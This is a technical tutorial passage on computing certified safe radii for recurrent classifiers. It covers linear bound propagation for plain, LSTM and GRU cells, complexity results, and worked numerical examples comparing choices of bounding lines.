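# Certified safe radii for recurrent neural networks: computing input perturbation bounds that cannot change the predicted class

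## What a safe radius is, and what a recurrent network computes

A recurrent neural network processes sequences, such as sentences, recorded speech, pen strokes or sensor readings. It reads a sequence piece by piece and carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each piece to the next. A recurrent classifier assigns the whole sequence to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might match a recording to one word of a small vocabulary, or a question to the kind of answer it calls for. Like other neural networks, recurrent classifiers often classify an input correctly but put a very similar input in another class. Sometimes the two inputs are so similar that a person can't notice any difference. The misclassified inputs are called adversarial examples. A certified safe radius is a distance around one particular input, together with a proof that no change to the input within that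 distance alters the predicted class.

Proofs are needed in applications where a mistake has serious consequences. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) are motivated by safety-critical control in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) opens with the example of a speech recogniser that must still classify the spoken word "stop" correctly when someone has tampered with the signal. Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) point out in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* that attacks cannot provide guarantees. A network that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one.

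### The recurrent classifier

The pieces of the sequence are its frames, x(1) to x(m). Each frame is a vector, that is, a list of numbers: the vector that stands for a word, or a slice of sound. At time step k the network combines the frame x(k) with the state left over from the previous step:

a(k) = σ(W a(k−1) + V x(k) + b)

Training sets the weight matrices W and V and the bias vector b, which are the same at every time step. The activation function σ is applied to each number separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, the sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. The starting state a(0) is usually all zeros. After the last frame, the network computes a score for each class from a(m), using another matrix and bias vector, and predicts the class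 with the highest score. The margin over a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. The prediction does not change as long as every margin remains positive.

For sequences of known length m, a recurrent network can be unrolled into a feed-forward network with m copies of the same cell, where frame k enters at copy k. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) proved for ReLU networks that the unrolled network computes the same outputs as the original on every sequence of length m. Most verification methods for recurrent networks rely on unrolling because it lets them use techniques already developed for feed-forward networks.

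The plain network overwrites its whole state at every step, so it has trouble retaining information for long. Two refinements add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current frame and the previous state and uses as multipliers. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second vector, the cell state. A forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, an input gate sets how much new content is added, and an output gate sets how much of the result passes into the ordinary state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) also uses gates, but it has fewer of them and no separate cell state.

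### How far an input may move

Measuring the distance between two inputs requires a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Suppose a frame consists of two numbers, and one rises by 0.3 while the other falls by 0.4. The l1 norm adds the sizes of the changes and gives 0.7. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5. The l-infinity norm takes the largest single change, 0.4. This change is therefore within a limit of 0.45 under the l-infinity norm but exceeds it under the other two.

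For a given radius, the l-infinity norm allows the most perturbations and the l1 norm the fewest, so the safe radius around an input is smallest in l-infinity and largest in l1. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), a method for computing certified radii of recurrent networks, reports average radii of 0.0190 in l-infinity, 0.2026 in l2 and 1.0551 in l1 for the same network. Radii measured in different norms therefore should not be compared.

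A sequence has many frames, and it matters which of them may move. The usual convention, which Ko and colleagues adopt, is that all of them may. Given an original sequence with frames x₀(1) to x₀(m) and a perturbation radius ε, the perturbation set contains every sequence whose frames satisfy

‖x(k) − x₀(k)‖ ≤ ε for every k from 1 to m

in the chosen norm. The frames move independently, and each has the full allowance ε to itself, so a sequence of fourteen frames can change by ε in fourteen places at once. It is also possible to let only some frames move, which suits text better.

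### The true limit, and bounds on either side of it

Let ε grow from zero. At first the perturbation set holds only sequences of the original class; at some point, unless the network is indifferent to its input, the set takes in one that the network classifies differently. That point is the maximum safe radius, the largest radius below which no perturbation changes the class. Wu and Kwiatkowska define it as the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example, and much of the literature calls it the minimum adversarial distortion. When every frame has its own allowance, the distance to a perturbed sequence is the movement of whichever frame moved most, and the maximum safe radius is

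r* = the minimum, over all sequences of another class, of max over k of ‖x(k) − x₀(k)‖

A certified radius is one that some method has proved safe. It cannot exceed r*, since beyond r* there is an adversarial example and hence nothing true to prove. A successful attack, on the other hand, is itself a sequence of another class, so its size cannot be smaller than the minimum over all such sequences. Hence

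certified radius ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ size of any successful attack

The certified radius can be much smaller than the perturbations found by successful attacks. Ko and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks with 64 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With four time steps, the certified l-infinity radius averaged 0.0219 and the successful attacks averaged 0.2957, about thirteen times as much. With fourteen time steps, the averages were 0.0087 and 0.3267, a difference of nearly forty times. The true limit lies between the two values. The longer networks were no easier to attack, so the certified radius probably shrank because the proof technique loses precision with every step, though a weaker attack on longer sequences would produce the same pattern.

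The same experiments include CLEVER, which estimates the maximum safe radius statistically, without a proof. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists both CLEVER and POPQORN as sources of verified radii, although only POPQORN proves its radii. For the network with fourteen time steps and 64 units, the CLEVER estimate in the l1 norm averaged 2.6018, while the perturbations found by attacks averaged 2.1149. If both averages cover the same inputs, then CLEVER's estimate for some of them was larger than a perturbation that had already changed the predicted class. A valid certified radius can be very small, but it cannot exceed the size of a successful attack.

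### What a failed proof means

A verifier, a program for proving that a radius is safe, is sound if it never certifies an unsafe radius. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every safe one. The ordering above requires only soundness. Completeness determines whether the certified radius can reach the maximum safe radius or stays below it.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a complete solver for feed-forward ReLU networks. Given enough time, it either proves that a radius is safe or finds a concrete adversarial input. Most verifiers for recurrent networks, including the LSTM verifier in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025), instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set and usually many that it cannot. If the predicted class scores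 highest everywhere in this larger set, the radius is safe. If another class scores higher somewhere in it, the radius may or may not be safe, because it may be that no input in the perturbation set produces that output.

For example, suppose some quantity s inside the network ranges from 0 to 2 over the perturbation set, and class A scores s + 1 while class B scores s. Class A always wins by exactly 1. A verifier that bounds the two scores separately finds that A's score lies between 1 and 3 and B's between 0 and 2. It cannot rule out A scoring 1 while B scores 2, so the proof fails even though the input is safe. POPQORN's test has this form, comparing a lower bound on the predicted class's score with an upper bound on each rival's score.

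A verifier that returns "False" has not always found a counterexample. The tool of Akintunde and colleagues prints "False" together with a counterexample, but the splitting procedure in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) returns it without one when it reaches a preset depth or runs out of neurons to split. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) notes that over-approximation can prove that an input is safe but not that it is unsafe. Only an attack or a complete solver can show that an input is unsafe.

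### Why not compute the exact value

Complete verifiers exist, but they can take too long to run to replace bounds. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network maps any input in a given region to an output in another given region. Finding an adversarial example in an l-infinity perturbation set is a problem of this type, where the output region contains every output that scores some rival class at least as high as the predicted class. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, would also give polynomial-time solutions to a large family of search problems for which researchers have found none in decades.

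Their argument builds a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements hold. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Negation is then 1 − x, and a clause over q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which equals 1 if any of the three is 1 and equals 0 otherwise. Add up the results for n clauses, and the output n is reachable exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A further ReLU construction has to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, because a network accepts everything in between as well.

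Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and closed gaps in this proof. One gap concerned the claim that a guessed input is easy to check, which is true only if writing the input down takes a reasonable number of digits. They instead guess whether each ReLU's input is negative. Once those choices are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming solves the rest in polynomial time. The problem is hard because n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of choices. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. A recurrent ReLU network that reads just one frame is a network with a single hidden layer, so the problem is NP-hard for recurrent networks too.

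Even approximating the maximum safe radius is hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, for the l1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one unless P = NP, where n is the number of neurons. Like the NP-completeness result, this concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. But verification can also be slow in practice. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove one input safe at an l-infinity radius of 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. For another input, it found an adversarial example at 0.05 and proved there was none at 0.025, so the maximum safe radius lies between the two.

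Weng and colleagues gave up completeness and replaced each undecided ReLU with a pair of straight lines that enclose it. On small networks, where Reluplex could compute the exact radius, their certified radii were two to three times smaller than the exact values, but their method ran more than 10,000 times faster. This approach made certified radii practical for feed-forward networks, and much of the work on recurrent networks follows it.

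### What recurrence adds

Methods for feed-forward networks typically assume that the whole input enters at the first layer. In an unrolled recurrent network, a new perturbed frame enters at every copy of the cell, and its effect combines with the uncertainty already in the state.

The uncertainty also passes through the same weights again and again. Take a single hidden unit with tanh activation and recurrent weight w, and suppose that each perturbed frame can shift the number entering the tanh by at most d. Since tanh never enlarges a difference, the error in the state after m steps is at most

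d (1 + |w| + |w|² + … + |w|^(m−1))

For w = 0.5, this bound stays below 2d however long the sequence is. For w = 1.5 and fourteen steps, it reaches about 582d. The true state of a tanh unit always stays between −1 and 1, so when the bound grows this large, most of the growth comes from looseness in the bound rather than from actual changes in the network's state. Much of the technical work in the field aims to limit this growth.

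Gates add a further difficulty because an LSTM multiplies a sigmoid of one quantity by the tanh of another, so the effect of an error in either factor depends on the value of the other. The product is a surface over two variables, so it can't be enclosed by a pair of lines as a function of one variable can. Ko and colleagues call this cross-nonlinearity. The exact methods offer little help because they work through the linear pieces of the ReLU one case at a time, and the sigmoid and tanh have none.

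### Who came first

Ko and colleagues presented POPQORN at a machine-learning conference in June 2019. They described the robustness of recurrent networks as an open problem and their method as, to their knowledge, the first to quantify it with guarantees. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the broader claim that theirs is the first study of the robustness properties of recurrent networks.

The wider claim does not hold up well. Another conference had accepted a paper by Akintunde and colleagues on 1 November 2018. They unroll a ReLU recurrent network and translate it into a mixed-integer linear program (linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). The resulting verifier is sound and complete for runs of bounded length, which is a stronger kind of guarantee about a recurrent network than POPQORN's. They also believed they were first, writing that "no method for verifying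 RNNs or agents based on them currently exists". Ko and colleagues do not cite them.

Akintunde and colleagues tested a controller with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum to keep it upright, and checked whether the pendulum could tip past a given angle within eight steps. They did not compute a radius around a given input or treat LSTMs or GRUs, and they set aside research on adversarial examples as having different aims. Because the controller chooses its push by taking the larger of two scores, they could have used their encoding to check for class changes, but did not. Of the two works, POPQORN was the first to certify a distance within which a recurrent classifier keeps its class, and it did so for gated networks as well as plain ones.

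Later surveys have treated the two lines of work separately. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) begins its account of certified recurrent networks with POPQORN, while *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the mixed-integer work as the first effort to verify agents with memory.

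## Linear bounds for a plain recurrent network, step by step

POPQORN certifies a radius by enclosing every activation function between two straight lines. Each class score then has lower and upper bounds that are linear in the input frames, and a short formula gives the extreme values of a linear function over a perturbation set. This technique, linear bound propagation, comes from work on feed-forward networks. Weng and colleagues used it for ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended it to tanh and other smooth activations in a method named CROWN. Ko and colleagues adapted the derivation to recurrent networks in POPQORN.

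### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network reads two frames, each a single number, and has one hidden unit:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(h1 + x2)

The score for class A is h2, and the score for class B is always 0.6. In the notation of the previous section, both weights are 1, and the bias and the starting state are 0. For the input (0.2, 1.0), the states are h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 1.2, so the network predicts A with a margin of 0.6.

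Raising either frame never lowers A's score, so the most harmful perturbation lowers both frames by ε. As long as ε is at most 0.2, x1 stays non-negative and h2 falls to 1.2 − 2ε, which is 0.8 at ε = 0.2. Beyond that point the first ReLU returns 0, so only the change in the second frame lowers h2 further, to 1 − ε. This reaches 0.6 at ε = 0.4, so the network's maximum safe radius is 0.4, and no sound method can certify more.

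### Two lines around each activation

Write y(k) = W a(k−1) + V x(k) + b for the pre-activations at step k, the values that enter the activation function. Suppose for the moment that the verifier already has a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each of them, valid for every sequence in the perturbation set. It then needs two lines that satisfy

α_L y + β_L ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U y + β_U for every y between l and u

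Outside this range the lines may cross the curve, because no perturbed sequence leads there. A narrow range therefore permits close lines.

For ReLU there are three cases. If l is at least 0, the function returns its input unchanged, and the line y serves as both bounds. If u is at most 0, the function returns 0, and so do both lines. Neither case loses any precision. If the range crosses zero, the best upper line is the chord, which joins the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

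u (y − l) / (u − l)

Any line a·y with a slope a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the function. Weng and colleagues gave the lower line the same slope as the chord, u/(u − l), so the two lines are parallel. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* uses the same lines for recurrent networks.

CROWN instead picks the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the function. That area is

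(1 − a) u²/2 + a l²/2

This expression is linear in a, so it is smallest at slope 1 when u is at least |l| and at slope 0 otherwise. On feed-forward image classifiers with 1,024 units per layer, Zhang, Weng and colleagues obtained average certified radii 19 to 26 per cent larger with this rule than with parallel lines.

The tanh curve has no straight pieces, so linear bounds lose some precision even on a range that lies on one side of zero. To the right of zero the curve is concave, flattening as y grows. The chord between the end points of a range therefore lies below the curve, and the tangent at any point in the range lies above it. On the range from 0 to 1, for example, the chord is 0.762y and the tangent at 0.5 is 0.786y + 0.069. To the left of zero the curve is convex, so the chord is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound.

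On a range that crosses zero, the upper line starts at the left end point of the curve and touches the curve again at some point d to the right of zero. At d the line and the curve have the same slope:

1 − tanh²(d) = (tanh(d) − tanh(l)) / (d − l)

The equation has no simple closed-form solution, so the program finds d numerically. If d lies beyond u, the chord can serve as the upper line. The lower line is the mirror image: it starts at the right end point and touches the curve to the left of zero. On the range from −1 to 1, both lines have slope 0.816 and are 0.109 apart. On the range from −2 to 2, they have slope 0.582 and are 0.398 apart, so doubling the range more than triples the gap. At y = 2 the upper line reaches 1.36, although tanh never exceeds 1.

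Finding these lines takes little time. In experiments by Zhang, Weng and colleagues, networks with smooth activations took about 20 per cent longer to certify than ReLU networks.

### From the score back to the frames

The score of a class is S a(m) + e, where the row S contains its output weights and e is its bias. To certify the predicted class, the verifier needs a lower bound on this score. Unit r of the last state contributes S_r a_r(m). If S_r is positive, this contribution is smallest when a_r(m) is smallest, so the lower line gives a valid bound. If S_r is negative, the contribution is smallest when a_r(m) is largest, so the verifier uses the upper line.

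After this replacement, the bound is a linear function of y(m). The verifier then replaces y(m) with its definition, which contains the frame x(m) and the previous state a(m−1). The coefficients of x(m) are now fixed. The verifier treats the coefficients of a(m−1) as it treated the output weights at step m. It checks their signs, picks a line for each unit, and replaces y(m−1) with its definition. This process, called back-substitution, continues until the verifier reaches the known starting state.

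In symbols, let ω(k) be the row of coefficients on the state a(k), starting with ω(m) = S. For each unit r, the verifier takes the slope and intercept of the lower line if ω_r(k) ≥ 0 and those of the upper line otherwise. Multiplying each coefficient by its slope gives a row Λ(k) of coefficients on y(k), and multiplying each coefficient by its intercept and adding up the products gives a constant t(k). The coefficients for the step before are

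ω(k−1) = Λ(k) W

For a sequence of m time steps the result is

score ≥ e + Λ(1) W a(0) + Σ [ Λ(k) V x(k) + Λ(k) b + t(k) ], summed over k from 1 to m

Exchanging the two lines gives an upper bound on a rival's score. Each step of the substitution adds a term for that step's frame, whereas in a feed-forward network the input appears only once, at the end. The signs of ω(k) can also differ between steps even though W is the same throughout, so the bound may use a unit's lower line at one step and its upper line at the next.

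### The most harmful frames

The verifier now has to find the smallest value of this linear function when every frame may move by ε. Because the frames move independently, it can treat the terms one at a time. Moving frame k by a vector δ changes the bound by v·δ, where v = Λ(k) V is the row of coefficients on that frame and v·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Hölder's inequality limits this change:

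|v·δ| ≤ ‖v‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The perturbation is measured in the norm with index p, and q is the index of its dual norm, so 1/p + 1/q = 1 (counting 1/∞ as 0). The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other.

With coefficients (5, −12) and ε = 0.1, the l-infinity norm allows both numbers in the frame to change by 0.1, which can lower the bound by 0.1 × (5 + 12) = 1.7. Under the l1 norm, the absolute changes can total at most 0.1. The bound falls most when only the number whose coefficient is larger in absolute value changes, giving a decrease of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. Under the l2 norm, the largest decrease is 0.1 times the length of the coefficient vector, or 0.1 × 13 = 1.3. Some allowed perturbation always produces the largest decrease, so this step doesn't make the bound any looser.

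The guaranteed lower bound on the score, a single number, is therefore

γ_L = e + Λ(1) W a(0) + Σ [ Λ(k) V x₀(k) − ε ‖Λ(k) V‖_q + Λ(k) b + t(k) ]

The upper bound γ_U adds the ε terms instead of subtracting them. If γ_L of the predicted class exceeds γ_U of every other class, the radius ε is safe. The slopes and intercepts inside Λ(k) and t(k) depend on the ranges, which widen as ε grows, so γ_L does not fall linearly with ε. No formula gives the largest provable ε, so POPQORN looks for it by binary search.

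Bounding the two scores separately can make the verifier miss a valid proof, as in the earlier example where class A scored s + 1 and class B scored s. Zhang, Weng and colleagues mention a fix that adds almost no computation, which is to subtract the rival class's output weights from those of the predicted class and substitute the difference backwards. In that example, the coefficient on s becomes 0 before the verifier bounds anything, so the margin is exactly 1.

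### Where the ranges come from

The derivation so far has taken the limits l and u as given. The verifier computes them from the first time step onward, bounding each pre-activation in the same way as a class score.

At the first step, y(1) = W a(0) + V x(1) + b is linear in the frame, so Hölder's inequality gives its exact range, which determines the lines at step 1. To bound y(2), the verifier substitutes back through the activations of step 1, using rows of W in place of the output weights, once for the lower limits and once for the upper ones. The ranges of y(2) determine the lines at step 2, which the verifier needs to compute the ranges of y(3), and so on. It needs the ranges of y(m) before it can bound the scores.

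Computing the range of each state once and deriving the next range from it would take less computation, but would lose information about how the units vary together. Suppose two units at one step rise and fall by the same amount, up to 0.3, in response to the same frame, and a unit at the next step subtracts one from the other. The frame's effects through these two units cancel, yet their separate ranges allow a change of up to 0.6 in either direction.

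Storing a pair of linear bounds for each state and substituting them at the next step keeps some of the dependencies between units but still loses precision. If two units both depend on an uncertain ReLU further back, and the next step subtracts one from the other, the stored bounds combine the lower line for one unit with the upper line for the other. Back-substitution first adds up the coefficients along both paths. The uncertain ReLU drops out of the bound if they cancel; otherwise, the verifier applies one line, chosen by the sign of the total. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) gives this as the practical reason for computing intermediate bounds in a backward pass as well, because the sign is available only after multiplying the weights and slopes of the later layers.

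This precision makes bounds for long sequences slow to compute. The ranges at step k require substitution through k − 1 earlier steps, so a network with m time steps needs m(m − 1)/2 substitutions for its ranges and another m for the scores. The total is 10 for four time steps and 105 for fourteen. With n hidden units, each substitution multiplies n × n matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Zhang, Weng and colleagues accordingly give the running time for m layers as O(m²n³). The same running time applies to a recurrent network unrolled over m time steps, if its frames and its set of classes are no larger than its state. Running the same network on one sequence takes only about mn² operations. The binary search repeats the whole bound calculation for each value of ε it tries.

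The computation still takes only polynomial time. CROWN certified feed-forward networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute per input on one processor core. Ko and colleagues ran all their experiments except the LSTM certifications in about ten hours on a single graphics card.

### The example worked through

For ε up to 0.2, the first pre-activation of the example network, which is x1, ranges from 0.2 − ε to 0.2 + ε and does not cross zero. The linear bounds on both ReLUs are exact, so the lower bound on the margin equals the true minimum, 0.6 − 2ε, which is positive in this range. Any choice of bounding lines therefore certifies a radius of at least 0.2.

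Above 0.2 the first range crosses zero, with l = 0.2 − ε and u = 0.2 + ε. Let a be the slope of the lower line, so that h1 ≥ a·x1. To find the range of the second pre-activation, h1 + x2, the verifier inserts this line:

h1 + x2 ≥ a·x1 + x2 ≥ a(0.2 − ε) + 1 − ε

The right-hand side is smallest when a = 1, and even then it equals 1.2 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.6. The second ReLU therefore returns its input unchanged, and A's score has the same lower bound. Subtracting B's score of 0.6 gives

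margin ≥ 0.4 − ε − a(ε − 0.2)

The true minimum of the margin in this region is 0.4 − ε. The last term is the price of the lower line, and it grows with the slope. With the chord slope,

a = u/(u − l) = (0.2 + ε)/(2ε)

and the bound becomes

margin ≥ 0.4 − 1.5ε + 0.02/ε

It reaches zero where 1.5ε² − 0.4ε − 0.02 = 0, at ε ≈ 0.310. The other two slopes give linear equations, which are easy to solve.

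| Lower line for h1 | Lower bound on the margin, ε above 0.2 | Certified radius | Area between line and ReLU at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slope 1 | 0.6 − 2ε | 0.300 | 0.005 |
| chord slope | 0.4 − 1.5ε + 0.02/ε | about 0.310 | 0.025 |
| slope 0 | 0.4 − ε | 0.400 | 0.125 |

At ε = 0.3, x1 ranges from −0.1 to 0.5. The line with slope 1 matches the ReLU exactly on the positive part, which is five sixths of the range, and stays close to it on the rest. The line with slope 0 matches the ReLU only on the negative part, and the area between the two is 25 times as large. Yet slope 0 certifies the full radius of 0.4, while slope 1 certifies only 0.3. In this network u is larger than |l| for every ε above 0.2, so CROWN's area rule always selects slope 1, which is the worst of the three choices.

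### Why a close fit can give a smaller radius

The area measures how well the line fits over the whole range, while the certificate depends on the bound at the most harmful input. In the example, that input has x1 at the bottom of its range, which is −0.1 when ε = 0.3. The ReLU and the line with slope 0 both return 0 there. The line with slope 1 returns −0.1, and its fit at 0.4 or 0.5 does not affect the proof.

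Slope 0 is not always the better choice. Suppose a second hidden unit also carried x1 forward, with a negative weight, so that the score depended on h1 − x1/2. For x1 between −0.1 and 0.5, the true minimum is 0, at x1 = 0. Slope 0 gives a lower bound of −0.25, the minimum of −x1/2. Slope 1 gives a tighter bound of −0.05, the minimum of x1/2, and slope 1/2 would give the exact answer. The ReLU and its range are the same as before, so the best line depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

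Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, found the same effect with smooth activations. Their example is a feed-forward network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid units whose pre-activations range from −2 to 2. Lines chosen to minimise the enclosed area bound the margin between −0.079 and 6.073, so the proof fails because the margin could be negative. Tangents at the two ends of the range are about six times as far apart, but they bound the margin between 0.177 and 5.817, which proves that it is positive.

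They also compared three published verifiers, each with its own rule for choosing lines, on 20 feed-forward networks. One had the largest average radius on 13 networks and another on the remaining 7, although the two never differed by more than 3 per cent. The third trailed on all 20, by up to 22 per cent. So the choice of lines matters in practice, but none of these rules is best for every network.

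Networks whose weights are all non-negative are an exception. For these, Zhang, Wu and colleagues proved that choosing the lines for each sigmoid-like neuron separately, in a particular way, also gives the best lines for the whole network. In the ReLU example, non-negative weights would make every path from x1 to the score push in the same direction, so the most harmful value of x1 would always be the lowest, and a lower line should be exact there. Trained recurrent networks normally have weights of both signs. Finding the best lines for the whole network is then a non-convex optimisation problem, in which a search can get stuck at a solution that is not the best.

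The ReLU lies above both the line with slope 0 and the line with slope 1, so a verifier could also keep both as lower bounds. But the number of constraints can then grow exponentially as the verifier substitutes them layer by layer. A linear programming solver can handle several lines per neuron without this growth, but it takes much more computation than the closed formula.

With one line on each side, the solver generally gives no tighter bound than back-substitution. In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved that CROWN's bound equals the optimum of the corresponding linear program, provided that both use the same lines and keep them fixed throughout the calculation. Back-substitution therefore adds no looseness beyond that of the lines. The lines can also change during the calculation, because each bound is a valid inequality by itself. For example, the verifier may give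 a neuron slope 0 when bounding one later unit and slope 1 when bounding another. Lyu and colleagues use this freedom to optimise the slopes, and note that the idea applies to POPQORN in theory.

### How slack builds up over a sequence

Slack is the difference between a bound and the true value. Each replacement of an activation by a line discards the gap between the two, multiplied by the coefficient in front of that activation. For any particular sequence in the perturbation set, adding up the discarded amounts gives

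score − its linear lower bound = Σ |ω_r(k)| × gap_r(k), summed over all units r and steps k

where gap_r(k) is the distance between the activation of unit r at step k and the line that replaced it. Slack from step k reaches the score through ω(k), which contains one factor W and one set of slopes for each later step.

As with the single tanh unit in the previous section, a recurrent weight below 1 in size shrinks the slack from early steps, while a larger one can magnify it. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* illustrates its method with a network in which an uncertain neuron at the first step loosens the final bounds more than one at the second, because its error passes through the recurrence. According to the formula, this happens only in networks whose weights and slopes don't shrink the error too much along the way.

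Early slack also loosens the final bound indirectly. It widens the ranges of later pre-activations, and wider ranges force the later lines further from the curve. If we add a third step, h3 = ReLU(h2 + x3), to the example network, use h3 as class A's score, and take the frames (0.2, 0.1, 1.0) with ε = 0.25, the area rule chooses slope 1 at both uncertain steps. The lower bound on A's score is then 1.3 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.55, while the true minimum is 0.75. The line at step 1 accounts for 0.05 of the 0.2 gap, and the line at step 2 accounts for 0.15.

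The slack from step 1 does indirect harm by widening the range at step 2. The true range of h1 + x2 is −0.15 to 0.8, but the computed range is −0.2 to 0.8. The upper line at step 2 is the chord over this wider range, and its largest distance from the ReLU, at zero, rises from 0.126 to 0.16. A's lower bound doesn't use the upper line because all the weights are positive, but in a network with negative weights the larger gap would add to the slack at the next step. The effect can be stronger for tanh because the gap between its lines grows quickly with the range.

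Plain networks with 32 hidden units also lose certified radius on longer sequences, as those with 64 did earlier. Ko and colleagues report that their average l-infinity radius fell from 0.0190 with four time steps to 0.0131 with seven and 0.0083 with fourteen. The l2 radius fell proportionally more, from 0.2026 with four steps to 0.0493 with fourteen, but part of this drop arises because the radius is measured per frame. If each frame can move by ε, a sequence of m frames can move by √m × ε in total. Measured over the whole sequence, the l2 radius fell from 0.405 to 0.184, a factor of 2.2. This is close to the factor of 2.3 in the l-infinity norm, which needs no such correction. A separate network was trained for each length, so slack in the bounds may not explain the entire loss.

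## Bounding the gates of LSTM and GRU networks

Each product in an LSTM or GRU cell multiplies two uncertain numbers, a gate and the quantity it controls. Verifiers for gated networks therefore bound each product with planes, which are linear functions of the two variables that lie entirely above or below the product on a given rectangle. Once every product has a plane above it and a plane below it, back-substitution works much as it does in a plain network. The main difficulty is finding good planes quickly, because a network needs thousands of them.

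### The equations

From here on, σ is the sigmoid, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. At time step k, an LSTM computes three gates and a vector g(k) of new content:

input gate: i(k) = σ(W_i a(k−1) + V_i x(k) + b_i)

forget gate: f(k) = σ(W_f a(k−1) + V_f x(k) + b_f)

output gate: o(k) = σ(W_o a(k−1) + V_o x(k) + b_o)

new content: g(k) = tanh(W_g a(k−1) + V_g x(k) + b_g)

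It then updates the cell state c(k) and the ordinary state a(k):

c(k) = f(k) ⊙ c(k−1) + i(k) ⊙ g(k)

a(k) = o(k) ⊙ tanh(c(k))

A GRU has a reset gate r(k) and an update gate u(k):

reset gate: r(k) = σ(W_r a(k−1) + V_r x(k) + b_r)

update gate: u(k) = σ(W_u a(k−1) + V_u x(k) + b_u)

new content: n(k) = tanh(W_n (r(k) ⊙ a(k−1)) + V_n x(k) + b_n)

new state: a(k) = u(k) ⊙ a(k−1) + (1 − u(k)) ⊙ n(k)

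Some implementations apply the reset gate after multiplying by W_n instead of before, which makes no difference to the kind of product involved.

An LSTM unit computes three products at each time step. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, giving the form σ(v)z, where v is the gate's pre-activation. The input and output gates each multiply a tanh, giving σ(v)tanh(z). In a GRU, which also has three products, the reset and update gates both multiply the old state, giving σ(v)z. The third product multiplies a tanh by 1 − u(k), where u(k) is the update gate. This factor equals the sigmoid of the negated pre-activation, so the product also has the form σ(v)tanh(z). A verifier that can bound these two functions can therefore handle both kinds of cell.

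The GRU's reset product is part of the input to a tanh, so the verifier has to bound the product before it can bound that input. In an LSTM, the difficulty is the cell state. The hidden state always stays between −1 and 1, but the cell state can grow by almost 1 at every step, so its range may become wide in a long sequence.

### Why lines are not enough

Suppose the gate's pre-activation v lies between −1 and 1, so that the gate σ(v) lies between 0.269 and 0.731. As v increases, the product σ(v)z rises from 0.538 to 1.462 if z = 2, falls from −0.538 to −1.462 if z = −2, and stays at 0 if z = 0. A bounding line that depends only on v has to hold in all these cases, so it cannot follow any of them closely.

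Tangents do not help either. For tanh, a tangent on the concave side of the curve is a valid upper bound. The surface σ(v)z has no such side. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* contains the short calculation: the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives is

−(σ(v)(1 − σ(v)))²

which is negative everywhere. The surface is therefore a saddle at every point, curving upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and every tangent plane cuts through it. A valid plane can touch the surface only at the edge of the rectangle.

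### What a plane gains over a constant

Take σ(v)z with v between −1 and 1 and z between 0 and 1. Its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 0.731, so these two constants are valid bounds, 0.731 apart everywhere. But z is never negative here, so multiplying 0.269 ≤ σ(v) ≤ 0.731 by z gives

0.269z ≤ σ(v)z ≤ 0.731z

The gap between these planes is 0.462z. It averages 0.231 over the rectangle, less than a third of the gap between the constants.

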